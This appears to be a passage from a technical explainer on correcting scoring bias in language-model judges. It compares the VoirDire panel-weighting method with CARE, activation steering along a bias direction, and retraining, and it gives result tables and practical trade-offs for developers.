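Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 judges on six datasets with numerical scores, and panels of 20 judges on six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences. The judges were open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. The rewrites changed formatting, wordiness or the order of two answers. The strongest competing method on each dataset below was CARE. This earlier method, partly by the same researchers, infers shared biases from the original scores alone.

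| Dataset | Plain average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp star ratings (mean error) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| Review-5K, ratings of research papers (mean error) | 2.483 | 1.957 | 1.862 |
| RewardBench 2 (accuracy) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (accuracy) | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (accuracy) | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

VoirDire beat every rival on all the datasets except CivilComments. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher than the best rival's. On Yelp, its error was 26.8% lower than the best rival's, but Yelp is an outlier. On the other five datasets with numerical scores, its error was only 2.5% to 4.8% lower.

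Tuning the method requires labelled data, although making the pairs does not. Shin and Sala set aside 10% or 15% of each dataset, with its labels, to choose α and ρ and to select two to six kinds of rewrite from 12 to 53 candidates. A developer with that many labels, about 500 for Yelp, could instead fit a regression that predicts the label from the judges' scores. Shin and Sala did not compare their method with such a regression, so it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from the pairs and how much from the labels.

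### Which part helps

The tuned value of α was zero on three datasets, including CivilComments, so the rewrites affected only the weights there. On all six datasets with labels or preferences, the weights alone beat principal component analysis, a standard method that follows the largest shared variation in the scores. Adding damping improved accuracy further on three of the five datasets where α was above zero.

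On Yelp, by contrast, damping produced nearly all of the gain. It lowered the error of principal component analysis from 1.054 to 0.507, but raised the error of a plain average from 1.089 to 1.605 and that of CARE from 0.694 to 7.098. One likely reason for the increases is that damped scores no longer lie on the original scale, as when (6, 8) became (−1, 1). On Review-5K, damping improved every method, and CARE's error fell to 1.475, well below VoirDire's. Adding damping to an existing panel is therefore risky without labels to check the result.

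The judges whose scores changed most under rewriting also tended to agree less with the correct answers, though this varied between datasets. VoirDire generally gave these judges lower weights.

### How many pairs, and which ones

Eight pairs for each kind of rewrite gave most of the gain on numerical scores, and the gains levelled off between 32 and 64 pairs. With 32 pairs, the four kinds of rewrite chosen for Yelp required 4 × 32 × 11 = 1,408 extra scores. Trying all 30 candidates would require 10,560. Adding pairs reduces sampling error, but not the error from rewrites that change the substance.

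Shin and Sala also measured how far a panel's score moves when an answer gains decorative formatting or invented references. With VoirDire, formatting moved the score by an average of 0.304 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.418 for CARE and 0.506 for a plain average. Invented references moved it by 0.234, 0.286 and 0.325 points, respectively. This test did not measure accuracy.

They then calibrated VoirDire on related rewrites, such as numbered lists for the formatting test and a claim of expert authorship for the references test. Calibration on related formatting retained 72% to 81% of the benefit on the original formatting test. On the references test, calibration on related signs of authority retained 98% to 100%, and calibration on formatting rewrites did about as well (91% to 103%). Calibration on signs of authority retained only 60% to 75% on the formatting test.

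The percentages measure improvement over principal component analysis, which did worst on both tests, with movements of 1.283 and 0.876 points. With related formatting rewrites, the movement on the formatting test is still roughly 0.49 to 0.58 points, about the same as with a plain average. On the references test, both kinds of calibration still beat the average. Transfer is therefore useful for some attributes, but a developer who cares about formatting should include the actual formatting in the pairs.

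### A bias direction inside the judge

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for scoring bias in the activations. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that do not affect correctness, such as "[citation needed]" or a note that only 19% of earlier reviewers liked the answer. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by 0.36 points out of ten for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the others. Favourable cues had much less effect.

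To find the direction of a bias, Xu and colleagues:

1. gave the judge each answer with and without the cue,
2. kept the pairs in which the cue lowered the score by at least two points,
3. recorded the activations just before the judge gave its score, and
4. summarised the differences as one direction v, for example by taking their main axis of variation.

Other versions of the last step train a classifier to separate biased from ordinary activations. The researchers then changed the activations h at one layer to

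h′ = h + αv

and let the judge finish. A positive α adds the bias to a clean answer, and a negative α should remove it.

Adding the direction for bad reviews to clean answers in Llama-3.1-8B moved the scores by 3.43 points, while random directions of the same size moved them by 0.31 on average. To test removal, Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of biased and original scores. The table shows how much of this distance each correction closed.

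| Cue | Changing activations | Same, on answers not used to find v | Rewriting the answer neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 62% | 54% | 11% |
| Bad reviews | 61% | 51% | 9% |
| "Raw AI output" note | 52% | 45% | 15% |

Rewriting is a weak method to compare against here, because deleting an added note would restore the original answer exactly. Xu and colleagues excluded deletion because a developer would not normally know which cue someone had added.

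They compared the ranking of the corrected scores with the judge's original ranking, and did not measure accuracy against correct answers. The correlations between the rankings were 0.67 to 0.83. When they required a correlation of at least 0.85, the correction closed 38% to 45% of the distance. A corrected judge can therefore match the original distribution fairly well and still rank individual answers differently.

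They also corrected only answers that had already lost at least two points to the cue. In use, a developer would not know which answers these were, and the same correction might raise the score of an answer that deserved a low one. A detector could help select the answers to correct. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a simple detector based on the bias directions predicted which answers would lose points with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63.

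### Whether the direction carries over

Xu and colleagues tested transfer between biases by adding bias rather than removing it. Directions from other cues moved the scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, compared with 1.13 to 3.43 for the matching direction and 0.18 to 0.31 for random ones. A correction built for one bias would therefore probably remove only part of another. Directions in three models were also only partly similar.

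The shared part may not be specific to bias. The method keeps only pairs in which the score fell, so the resulting direction may partly represent a low score given for any reason. Substance pairs, which match a sound argument with a spoiled copy, could test this. If the direction from the sound argument to the spoiled copy resembled the bias direction, removing the bias direction would also make the judge penalize real errors less.

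The judge of factual arguments may have little bias to correct. An emotional rewrite lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only 0.07 points on average, and a scholarly one raised them by 0.17. Xu and colleagues did not try to correct either effect.

### Compared with retraining

The four kinds of correction need different access and carry different risks.

| Correction | Access needed | Data needed | What it may remove by mistake |
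|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or self-review | The prompt | The name of the bias, for a warning | Credit for useful detail that resembles the bias |
| VoirDire | Scores from several judges | Rewrites, and labels for tuning | Quality that moves the judges together with the bias |
| Changing activations | The judge's activations at every use | Pairs in which the cue changed the score | Low scores that an answer deserved |
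| Retraining on pairs | The judge's parameters, during training | Usually hundreds or thousands of pairs | Real qualities that the rewrites also changed |

Retraining can teach a judge to treat an attribute differently in different contexts, which VoirDire cannot do with one fixed set of weights. A retrained judge also takes no more compute to run than before, whereas VoirDire must run its whole panel on every answer, which takes a lot of compute if the scores are used to train a writer.

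If the judge is closed, a developer can start by changing the prompt and consider VoirDire if several judges with different weaknesses are available. Changing activations requires an open model, which can usually be retrained too. Changing activations is quicker to try than retraining and easy to undo, but the evidence for retraining includes accuracy on correct answers.

As with retraining, the developer should test any of these corrections on substance pairs. If two judges score a sound argument (8, 8) and its spoiled copy (3, 3), fully damping their shared level turns both sets of scores into (0, 0), and the panel's scores no longer reflect the error.
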